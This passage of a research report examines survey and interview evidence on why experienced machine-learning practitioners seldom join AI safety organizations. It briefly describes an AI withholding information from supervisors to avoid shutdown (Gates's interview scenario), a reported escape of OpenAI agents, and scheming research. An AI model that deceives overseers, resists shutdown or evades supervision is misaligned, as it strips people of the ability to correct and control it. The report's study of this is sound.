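| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
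| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

A substantial minority agreed with each of the first four statements. The share who think the risks are overstated and the share who think researchers should be concerned add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can think that the real risk is 2%, that newspapers make it sound like 50%, and that 2% is far too high.

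Hardly any of these respondents seemed hostile to safety research. The industry group disagreed most strongly that safety research wastes time, although it was also the most inclined to think the risks overstated. But it had only 14 to 18 people, depending on how many respondents gave their occupation, so one or two more could have changed its averages noticeably. The survey was also open to anyone with a year of professional machine-learning work or graduate-level courses, so many respondents were not experienced practitioners. People already interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply.

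A much larger survey, which University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024, seems to show far less concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Of the 99,516 people invited, all of whom had written AI papers, 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it. About three-quarters of the 4,260 people in the final sample worked at universities or research organizations.

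Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% partly reflects how the team sorted the answers, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears that AI is unsafe (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). If no answer fell into more than one of these five categories, they would total 12%, which is more than malicious use but still a small minority. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in academia and industry. Engineers therefore don't seem to be much more dismissive of extinction risk than professors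 are.

Newer evidence also shows that experts' concerns are spread widely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular choice received only about twice the share expected by chance.

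Both results are more encouraging for safety employers than the 3% figure. The AI Security Institute has a team working on misuse, and METR mainly tests models for dangerous capabilities. A practitioner who worries about criminals using chatbots and finds talk of extinction silly could do useful work at either organization, but may not know that such jobs count as AI safety.

### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

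The best-known survey on AI risk is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

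Several researchers objected to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part because many questions had a "doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey contained no explanation of how AI would kill everyone. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has also received money from donors linked to effective altruism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction.

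Critics can find support in the survey's results, because the forecasts varied with the wording of the question. Respondents asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task gave answers averaging 17 years away. Those asked for the probability by fixed future dates gave answers that implied 34 years. If wording can move a forecast by 17 years, it could probably turn a 2% risk into a 5% one. But if most respondents thought the idea of such a risk absurd, wording is less likely to have led two-fifths of them to put it at 10%.

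People who lead AI safety work give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5%, the same as the typical researcher's in 2023, to 95%. The leaders' estimates, unlike the researchers', covered every cause, including nuclear war. Some respondents also thought that humanity could lose power permanently without the future being bad.

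Critics of the leaders' survey noted that the organizers had mostly invited people who shared a particular set of views, and one organizer accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the risk is 25%, but better evidence of how far the views of people who run safety organizations differ from those of the people they want to hire.

### Why the surveys don't contradict each other

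These surveys measured respondents' greatest worry, their estimate of a probability, and their view of what people should do, so the same person can seem alarmed in one survey and relaxed in another. Policy views can also be stronger than the other two measures would suggest. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

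| Survey | What respondents gave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar | Median of 5% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Probability of extinction or similar by 2100, from any cause | Median of 25% |
| Field | Whether technical researchers should be concerned | 77% agreed |
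| Sandle | Whether frontier development should slow or stop | Over half in favor |

A computer-vision engineer might think AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and a 95% chance of filling the next election with fake videos. This engineer would worry most about misinformation, so the UCL team would not count them among the 3.4%, but their 5% estimate would match the AI Impacts median. They might also agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

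None of the three measures shows whether this engineer would apply for a safety job, since most people don't work on whatever worries them most. A more useful survey would ask experienced practitioners whether they would consider such a job and, if not, what would change their minds.

### Whether knowledge causes concern

The respondents in Field's survey who were least worried also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

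If learning about AI safety makes people worry more about AI, safety organizations could recruit more experienced practitioners by explaining the subject better. But causation could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field's comparison included safety researchers, who learned safety terms for their jobs.

About 20 people seem to have known scalable oversight well, and three of them agreed about the off switch. If seven of the 20 were safety researchers, who almost all disagreed, then roughly three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. Excluding the safety researchers would shrink the gap between the informed and everyone else from 26 percentage points to 18, and that gap would depend on the answers of 13 people. Field's other evidence is also weaker than it first appears, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental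 convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Field's survey also included an experiment, which is better suited to showing cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts included an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, a dramatic scenario of the near future, and, as a control, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

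This is weak evidence against the idea that practitioners would worry if someone explained the argument to them. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and few people change their view of their own profession that quickly. Unfamiliarity probably causes some of the doubt, since people can't reject an argument they have never heard, but there is little reason to expect a good leaflet to remove it.

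### The AI progress of 2026

Recent events have weakened the belief that AGI is distant more than the other four doubts. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and thought it was more than ten years from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts in 2025 gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems.

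AI that designs better AI also looks closer. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) says the idea seemed abstract and futuristic until recently, but considers it plausible given what today's systems can do in programming, mathematics and research. Field's and UCL's respondents answered before these advances, so the 42% who thought AGI was too far away to worry about would probably be smaller today.

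Practitioners who stop doubting that AI will become highly capable may still doubt that it will become dangerous. A model that proves a famous theorem when asked and then stops is still behaving like a tool. Someone who was sure in 2024 that AI would never do original mathematics may now accept that it will, but be equally sure that it will do no harm.

In UCL's survey, about half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, but only about 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They may not all expect AGI soon, but their answers suggest that convincing an engineer AGI is coming might lead them to apply to OpenAI's product teams rather than to a safety organization.

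### How many applicants doubt could cost

Some practitioners do doubt the risk, but how much this reduces applications depends on how worried someone has to be before they apply. Suppose the 43% who think the risks are overstated never apply, and everyone else applies at the same rate. Persuading all the doubters to apply at that rate too would increase applications by about 75%. If instead only people whose greatest worry is existential risk ever apply, nearly 97% of the profession would be too doubtful to apply.

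Even the remaining 3.4% might be enough to fill the jobs, because the field is so small. In the earlier invented example, 340 of the 10,000 experienced practitioners who change jobs each year would name existential risk as their greatest worry. That is about ten for each new job that suits people with their experience. So if employers are short of experienced applicants, something besides doubt must be keeping many of the 340 away.

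None of these surveys gives results by seniority, so it is hard to say whether veterans are more skeptical than newcomers. The young people in programs such as MATS are more worried than the average professor, but they chose to apply to a safety program and so may not be typical newcomers. Long experience could make researchers more or less skeptical. Older researchers remember decades of failed promises about AI, but 60% of the AI Impacts respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 17% said the first half.

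Beliefs about advanced AI differ between employers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies. The companies attract many experienced practitioners, and their staff have fewer doubts about AGI, which is consistent with doubt keeping people out of AI safety. But some staff may have lost their doubts only after joining and seeing the progress firsthand, and others may have joined for the money.

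The interviews also show that people can doubt rapid progress and still be concerned about AI. Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Nine of the 25 were academics, so at least four academics agreed. However, the sample leans toward people who take the subject seriously, because Field and colleagues found some participants through papers on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts.

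If doubt about the risk keeps experienced practitioners from applying, applications should rise as doubt falls. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI Impacts respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, and expectations have presumably moved further since. Employers kept reporting a shortage of senior people, which suggests that doubt is not the main cause, but the evidence is weak because the number of jobs also grew. Employers could now check whether applications from experienced practitioners rose after the mathematical results of autumn 2026, though those results might also have drawn people to frontier companies.

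Doubts about the risk from advanced AI very likely stop many experienced practitioners from considering alignment research (about 85% confidence). They are much less likely to be the main reason too few apply to AI safety organizations (perhaps 15%), because these organizations need only a few dozen experienced practitioners a year, and far more than that already think the risk is real.

Many people who accept the risk from advanced AI work at frontier companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond our ability to understand or control it. That is slightly more people than worked in the field of AI safety in 2025. Signing a statement is far easier than changing jobs, and some signers already do safety work. But even if all of the roughly 373 safety staff in the March count of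 four leading companies had signed, that would leave nearly 800 signers who already believe the danger is real but work on something else.

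## Why researchers who accept the risk still do not apply

People who think a problem is serious usually leave it to someone else. A heart surgeon may believe that antibiotic resistance will kill millions and still keep operating on hearts, because the surgeon's training, colleagues and patients are all tied to heart surgery. Many of the frontier-company employees who signed the July 2026 warning but don't work on safety may see AI risk much the same way.

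If this gap between concern and action is common among experienced practitioners, convincing more of them that AI is dangerous won't produce many applicants. They would also need a problem that suits their skills and a reason to think they should be the ones to solve it.

### Ninety-seven interviews in early 2022

The most detailed evidence comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, who interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. The invitations offered payment and didn't mention AI safety. Usually fewer than 5% of invitees replied, and Gates says this favored sociable researchers and those who wanted the money.

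Maheen Shermohammed and Gates analyzed the results in *analyze transcripts*. The median age of the 97 participants was about 30. At least 45 were students, at least 15 were professors, and 21 worked only in industry, so most were not experienced practitioners.

Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to replace people in all current jobs, and then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In Gates's example, an AI chief executive is told to maximize profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Engineers struggle to turn such wishes into a mathematical goal, so the AI may pursue something slightly different. The second was the instrumental convergence argument about shutdown. The same AI predicts that its plans will fail if people switch it off, so it sends its supervisors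 a one-page memo that omits some of what they should know.

Each argument persuaded 55 people by a generous count, which includes anyone who called the argument valid at any point. At least 18 of the 55 who accepted the first argument also called it invalid at another point. Objections were similar to those in later surveys: ordinary development would solve the problem, testing would catch it, or people would keep watch over the AI. Thirty of the 55 had not heard of AI alignment before, and less than an hour is little time to decide on a change of career.

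### Who would work on it

Gates also tried to find out whether people would work on alignment research themselves, and 55 gave some kind of answer. Three already did this work, and 13 were potentially interested. The analysis counts another 35 as a no, and the other four answers fit none of these groups. At least five of the 35 had said yes, but they meant research on current problems such as privacy or fairness.

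Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or an incentive. Those who weren't interested often felt that the problem wasn't theirs to address, because they had other priorities, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. Others thought they were too far from the forefront of this research to be a good fit. Many interviewees also assumed that companies, governments or society would keep the risks under control.

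| Would you work on alignment? | Accepted the first argument | Did not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| No | 25 | 9 |
| Potentially interested | 9 | 4 |
| Already working on it | 3 | 0 |
| No clear answer | 18 | 27 |

Two-thirds of the people who accepted the argument and gave a clear answer said no to AI safety work, and only 24% were potentially interested. Accepting the argument probably still makes people more interested, even though the share was higher, at 31%, among those who did not accept it. Gates tended not to ask skeptics whether they were interested, to avoid frustrating them, so the few who answered were probably unusually open to the idea. If the 27 skeptics without a clear answer would all have said no, the share of skeptics who were interested would fall to 10%.

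Shermohammed and Gates admit other weaknesses. Gates worded the question in many ways and asked it more often in later interviews. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, knowing what else each interviewee had said, and Gates did not check all of them. The interviews took place months before the release of ChatGPT, when an AI chief executive was much harder to imagine.

The question was also about research topics rather than jobs. Most of the interviewees were academics, who could have started an alignment project without leaving their university. If most were unwilling to do that, even fewer would have applied to a nonprofit. Engineers are different, since some might happily build software for METR without wanting to do alignment research. Gates's interviews included few engineers.

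### Five months later

In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask what had changed, and 82 replied. About half (42) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 said it led them to do anything new at work.

None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research. Among people who replied to the email, seven of the 28 who had said no to such research had done something new, compared with none of the 11 who had been potentially interested. If the interested people had been as likely to act as those who said no, the chance that none of them would have done so was only about 4%. The result could still be a fluke, since the analysis makes dozens of comparisons, and Gates doesn't know what people counted as a new action. But it suggests that some of the 13 were being polite, or that their interest faded once they returned to their own deadlines.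 Recruiters should expect far fewer researchers to apply for safety work than say they would consider it.

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for traits that predict how such conversations go. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and have more citations. But highly cited researchers were no more interested than others in working on alignment. Interest also varied little with age. Academics were slightly more interested than people in industry, and people who expected AGI sooner were more interested than those who expected it later.

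Gates concludes that interviewees' answers about working on alignment did not really measure whether they agreed with the arguments. Interviewees may instead have been considering whether they were free to take on a project that was close to their current research and fitted their own idea of alignment, which some confused with ethics. This would explain why agreement and interest were so loosely connected. It also implies that recruiters should offer researchers a specific problem close to their own work, since a general argument about the future leaves them to find one themselves.

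### Academics want problems and engineers want jobs

Surveys from the same period suggest that academics and people in industry need different kinds of help. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examines several of them, including one that AI Safety Support ran in early 2021. In that survey, academics were much more likely than people in industry to say that reading lists, overviews and project ideas would help them. People in industry were much more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to signal their ability.

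Academics have to choose their own research problems, whereas an engineer's employer usually supplies one. An engineer who joins the AI Security Institute can start on whatever the team is building. The lack of a suitable problem therefore better explains why professors and other research leads don't apply than why engineers don't, and engineers make up a large part of the shortage.

The survey is old, and only 31 academics and 89 people from industry answered that question. Its respondents were also already interested in AI safety. One person who worked on it estimated that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about the subject. The same person recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% wanted help that already existed but didn't know about it. Even 20% would mean that some willing people were held back by a lack of information, which is easy to fix.

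The review also covers 61 people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship afterwards, and only two planned to seek funding. Because they had already signed up for a course, their answers show what people do after deciding to enter the field and provide little evidence about practitioners who never make that decision.

The evidence on seniority conflicts. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers with five years' experience or less thought the risks were greater than more senior researchers did, but Gates found hardly any difference by age. Comparisons between academia and industry are even less reliable. The review finds academics more concerned about existential risk and industry more concerned about losing control of AI, while Gates interprets the same survey as showing more worry in industry.

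### Talking to more than 100 academics

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, ranging from quick chats beside a poster to talks for whole research groups. Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, and mostly spoke to other doctoral students. They were more open to the subject than Hobbhahn expected, and many asked how they could contribute. But even those who agreed that the problem was very big and knew they could help rarely changed what they did.

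Many researchers preferred to describe their existing work as safety work. Someone who makes image classifiers slightly more accurate, for example, might add a paragraph about reliability to the next grant application. Hobbhahn thinks this is understandable, because a doctoral student needs publications and AI safety had little standing in universities. Suggestions close to a person's current research worked best. Hobbhahn pointed people who trained neural networks towards interpretability, and those who worked on reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it) towards designing better rewards.

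Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn suggests that they had little reason to defer to a student, that they had lived through several waves of AI hype, and that their status depends on their current field. Concern for their status would keep professors away even if they were convinced of the risk. However, Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors, and some were intrigued.

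In a review of the post about a year later, Hobbhahn found people much more receptive but estimated that probably fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed their actions. By then Hobbhahn was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so the estimate is not really about researchers. It is also an impression, and Hobbhahn describes no systematic follow-up.

A field this small could get enough applicants even if well under one in ten of the people who accept the risk applied. Among the academics in Gates's interviews, 44% accepted both arguments. At that rate, 4,400 of the 10,000 experienced practitioners who change jobs each year in the earlier hypothetical example would accept the risk. Raising the share of those 4,400 who apply from 2% to 5% would increase the number of applicants from 88 to 220 without convincing anyone else of the risk.

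### Years invested in another specialty

A researcher who has spent fifteen years on computer vision knows which ideas have failed, which datasets are flawed and who can review a paper properly. Much of this knowledge loses its value in a new field. The decision to move should depend on how much less the researcher will achieve in the next few years, since the past fifteen are gone either way. If it takes two years to become productive again, that is 6% of the remaining career of someone with 35 years left to work, but 20% for someone with ten.

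Economists have found a "pivot penalty" in science, where research has less impact the further scientists move from their past work. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praises the data behind this finding but thinks the study neglects the benefits of pivoting and other possible explanations for the penalty, such as changes in what journals prefer.

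Lost expertise can't fully explain the penalty for changing fields, because the penalty appears before people have much expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programs are at a disadvantage if they come from another discipline. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage, although the evidence is only suggestive. Part of the penalty may therefore come from how a field judges outsiders. A robotics professor could reasonably fear that an AI safety employer would discount twenty years of robotics papers, and a recommendation from a respected colleague in AI safety might prevent that.

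*Become a better you* (2021) reports that scientists who changed direction more saw a larger rise in citations per paper, which is nearly the opposite of a penalty. One possible explanation, given in the study, is that they moved into fashionable fields where every paper gets more citations. The comparison also leaves out anyone who moved and then stopped publishing. But AI safety is growing quickly, so a researcher who moves into it now may benefit in the same way.

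Professors also have commitments to other people. Suppose a professor supervises five doctoral students who each take five years to finish, with one graduating every year. The current students can't abandon half-written theses, so only new students start on safety topics. Two years after the professor decides to switch, two of the five students work on safety, and the whole group takes five years to change over. Nearly all of this change would happen too late to be reported in reply to an email sent five months after an interview.

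Engineers lose much less by moving, because their coding skills are useful in any field. AI may also be reducing what researchers lose by moving. If it takes over routine experiments in computer vision, as MATS's interviewees expect it to in safety research, part of a vision specialist's expertise will lose value even if the specialist stays.

### Which reasons have weakened since 2022

Researchers who ask for examples in current systems are now much easier to answer. In 2022, Gates had to ask people to imagine an AI that evades its supervisors, but a recruiter can now point to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Researchers can still argue that such failures are ordinary security problems, but they can no longer call them hypothetical.

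Researchers who want a specific question also have more questions to choose from. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an alignment research agenda built around two problems: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered grants of up to £1 million for this work. AISI says the call invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

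AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so the applicants can't all have come from a few established safety groups. It shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. The response is the best sign so far that many researchers will apply when they are offered a defined problem and funding, and can keep their jobs.

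It doesn't show which of these mattered most. Academics routinely apply for grants, and some of the 800 may have relabeled existing projects, as Hobbhahn's acquaintances did. AISI also hasn't published how experienced the applicants were or how many were new to alignment.

Researchers may now be more likely to believe that others are already handling the problem. In 2022, a recruiter could truthfully tell a researcher that hardly anyone was working on AI safety. The field has grown since then, which could reassure someone who would rather keep working on robotics, even though the companies building AI have grown much faster.

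Specialization and competing priorities are probably the reasons that have changed least. A researcher who thinks that AI is dangerous and that malaria vaccines are also important can reasonably keep working on malaria.

### How much the gap explains

At least among academics, some researchers accept the risk but do not want to work on it. In principle, this should be more common among veterans, who have more invested in their specialties and less time to recover from a move. Gates found no clear difference in interest by age, but few of the interviewees were over 50, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

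If people stay away because they can't see where they would fit, employers with well-defined engineering work should attract experienced practitioners more easily than small organizations with an unfamiliar theory. The AI Security Institute, for example, should do better than Timaeus, whose research depends on a branch of mathematics that few engineers have studied. No published figures show whether it does. Transfers inside frontier companies fit this explanation, since a manager can give an engineer a specific safety task that uses their existing skills. But the engineer also gives up very little by transferring, which could be another reason for the move.

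The response to the Alignment Project suggests that interest rises when someone supplies a problem, but there is no earlier round to compare it with. An employer could get better evidence by writing to 2,000 researchers who recently published machine-learning papers. Half, chosen at random, would receive an ordinary job advert, and the rest would receive the same advert with a paragraph about a safety problem close to their latest paper. If the second group applied no more often, the lack of a suitable problem would be a poor explanation for why so few apply.

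Many academics who accept the risk very likely stay away because safety research doesn't fit their current work (about 85%). There is about an even chance that this is the main reason professors rarely apply. It is much less likely to be the main reason for experienced practitioners as a whole (perhaps 10%), because engineers can move into safety work without giving up a specialty and don't have to find their own research problem.

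A grant suits many professors better than a job, partly because it lets them move students into safety research one at a time. AISI had expected to reopen grant applications in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

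## Cultural distance from effective altruism and rationalism

Some critics think experienced practitioners avoid AI safety organizations because they find effective altruism and the rationalist community strange or objectionable. A professor with a grant can work on AI safety without joining the community that created the field, but a job at a nonprofit often means working with its members every day. If the critics are right, employers could attract more experienced practitioners without raising pay, by changing how they write, publish and present themselves.

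### Beliefs, language and social life

"Cultural distance" can mean at least three things. One is that an engineer may reject the community's beliefs. Apart from doubts about AI risk, the usual objections are to its moral outlook, such as choosing causes by calculation or treating the protection of the distant future as a key moral priority (longtermism). An engineer with these moral objections might take AI risk seriously and still refuse to work for anyone associated with those ideas.

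Other engineers may have no objection to effective altruism or rationalism but not know the field's terms or where its researchers publish. A job advert that mentions "x-risk" (existential risk) or "p(doom)" (someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe) would mean little to them.

Some practitioners may understand the ideas of effective altruism and rationalism but dislike the social world around them. A 45-year-old with two children might not want to join a team whose members also live together and go to the same parties.

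Rewriting the job advert would help only engineers who don't know the language of effective altruism and rationalism. Hiring people from more varied backgrounds might help those who dislike the social world around these movements. Engineers who object to the movements' beliefs may apply only to an employer with no ties to either.

### How the field came to have its own institutions

The publication Transformer traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) 25 years ago. Many prominent safety researchers say they joined the field because of his writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction. A few established academics, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, also took up the subject, but David Krueger says most academics dismissed it as "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, who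 studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the feeling that someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Universities and American science agencies showed little interest in alignment research, so researchers relied on donors who already worried about AI, most of whom were close to effective altruism. The same donors paid for training programs such as MATS and ARENA. Researchers discussed their results on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. A newcomer could therefore train, find funding and publish without dealing with a mainstream machine-learning researcher.

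*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical route into this community. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums and then chooses a career aimed at reducing AI risk. The route starts at university, so it doesn't reach someone who graduated in 2008 and has worked on search engines since.

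Some of the field's institutions also give little credit for experience gained elsewhere. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A professor with a hundred published papers might reasonably decline to build a new reputation by posting on a forum.

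Work and private life also overlap. According to Transformer, nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier company. METR has hired people from several funding and recruiting organizations linked to effective altruism. Academics also marry colleagues and hire their friends' students, but they are spread over hundreds of universities, while AI safety is concentrated in London and the Bay Area.

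### Why safety researchers did not write papers

In early 2023, Krueger published *Publish or perish*, a short post about conversations in which Krueger had urged safety researchers outside universities to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger replied that strangers might have useful expertise, and that mainstream researchers were becoming more interested in safety. The researchers then said they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

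Krueger suspected that this habit also protected them from competition. If a group's work is hard for outsiders to follow, anyone interested has to approach the group, and a more skilled rival is less likely to make its work obsolete. Krueger didn't accuse anyone of intending this. Several readers found the idea implausible, because forum posts are free and often easier to read than conference papers. They thought the researchers simply disliked formatting papers and arguing with reviewers.

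A better argument in the discussion of the post is that most of a paper's benefit goes to people other than its author. Suppose a safety researcher needs 100 hours to turn a forum post into a paper, and the paper saves 50 outsiders four hours each. The field saves 200 hours for 100 hours of work, but none of the saved time goes to the researcher. Researchers acting in their own interest will therefore publish too little.

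One commenter, who had worked on alignment full time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper about it, disagreed. The commenter argued that researchers already have a strong incentive to communicate, because it brings them jobs, grants and status, and that aiming for a conference could halve the research done on some projects. The commenter thought alignment researchers, like climate modelers, should spend most of their time improving their models or research with others in their field, in their own jargon.

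Climate science is a weak comparison for recruitment, because climate modelers can hire from university departments where people already know the field's jargon, while most of the machine-learning veterans that AI safety organizations want to hire don't know the jargon of AI safety. A practitioner who keeps up with the field through conference papers would not have seen work that appeared only on LessWrong. Leaving academia for an employer that doesn't publish would also make it harder to go back.

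This obstacle has shrunk since 2023. A later comment on the post describes significant movement towards academic publishing over the following two years. Mainstream researchers also now routinely put papers online before review. FAR.AI's founder Adam Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference.

### Jargon

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked, among other things, what big mistakes the field had made. According to *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, eight of the 17 thought the field had been too insular. Two of the eight wanted more contact with academia, and another two complained about jargon that puts newcomers off and makes the field sound like a cult.

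The interviewees are insiders guessing what outsiders dislike. A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI*, which covers the same interviews, also thought they were culturally close to Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder. People inside a community may notice that its vocabulary is odd before they realize that outsiders have never seen it.

Another reader defended the jargon, saying that "x-risk" is a useful concept and that no alternative obviously sounds less weird. Colleagues do need a short word for something they discuss every day, but a job advert can leave it out and describe the work, such as testing whether models deceive their users.

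Some evidence suggests that practitioners respond better to writing in their own field's language. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* ranks texts and talks by how much machine-learning researchers liked them. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ranked first. The researchers tended to dislike essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt also argues for taking future risks seriously, so the researchers weren't simply favoring the author least concerned about them. However, the texts differed in length and argument as well as style, and researchers who like an essay won't necessarily apply for a job.

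### Groupthink, reinvention and politics

Critics also object to the quality of the field's research, and some say a small group of friends and funders can mistake its own fashions for good judgment. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called "misguided" the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings. He blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them.

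Transformer also cites researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. They warn that a tight-knit group of authors who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behavior. These critics take scheming seriously and want better evidence for it, so a safety organization might want to hire skeptical scientists like them.

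Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and therefore "reinvent" known methods. This probably annoys veterans most. A forum post announcing a new technique may impress a student, but someone who published the same technique in 2017 will wonder whether the author has read the literature. Krueger has written that some established academics see LessWrong's users as highly confident people who know very little.

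Other critics object to effective altruism itself. The best-known attack is by Timnit Gebru (2022), a computer scientist who had spent two decades in Silicon Valley, who argues in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the movement drives the AI research agenda and has created a race to spread harmful systems. Kyunghyun Cho, another senior machine-learning researcher, raised concerns about the movement in VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges ‘hero scientist’ narrative*.

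Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott study how effective altruists claim scientific and technical expertise in three areas, one of which is AI safety. They find that effective altruists aim to direct research and redraw the boundaries of expert communities. An experienced practitioner might well resent this, since it can look like philosophers and donors telling engineers what to work on. According to Scientific American, some researchers were suspicious of a survey by AI Impacts because the group received funding from the effective altruism movement.

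### The case for a close community

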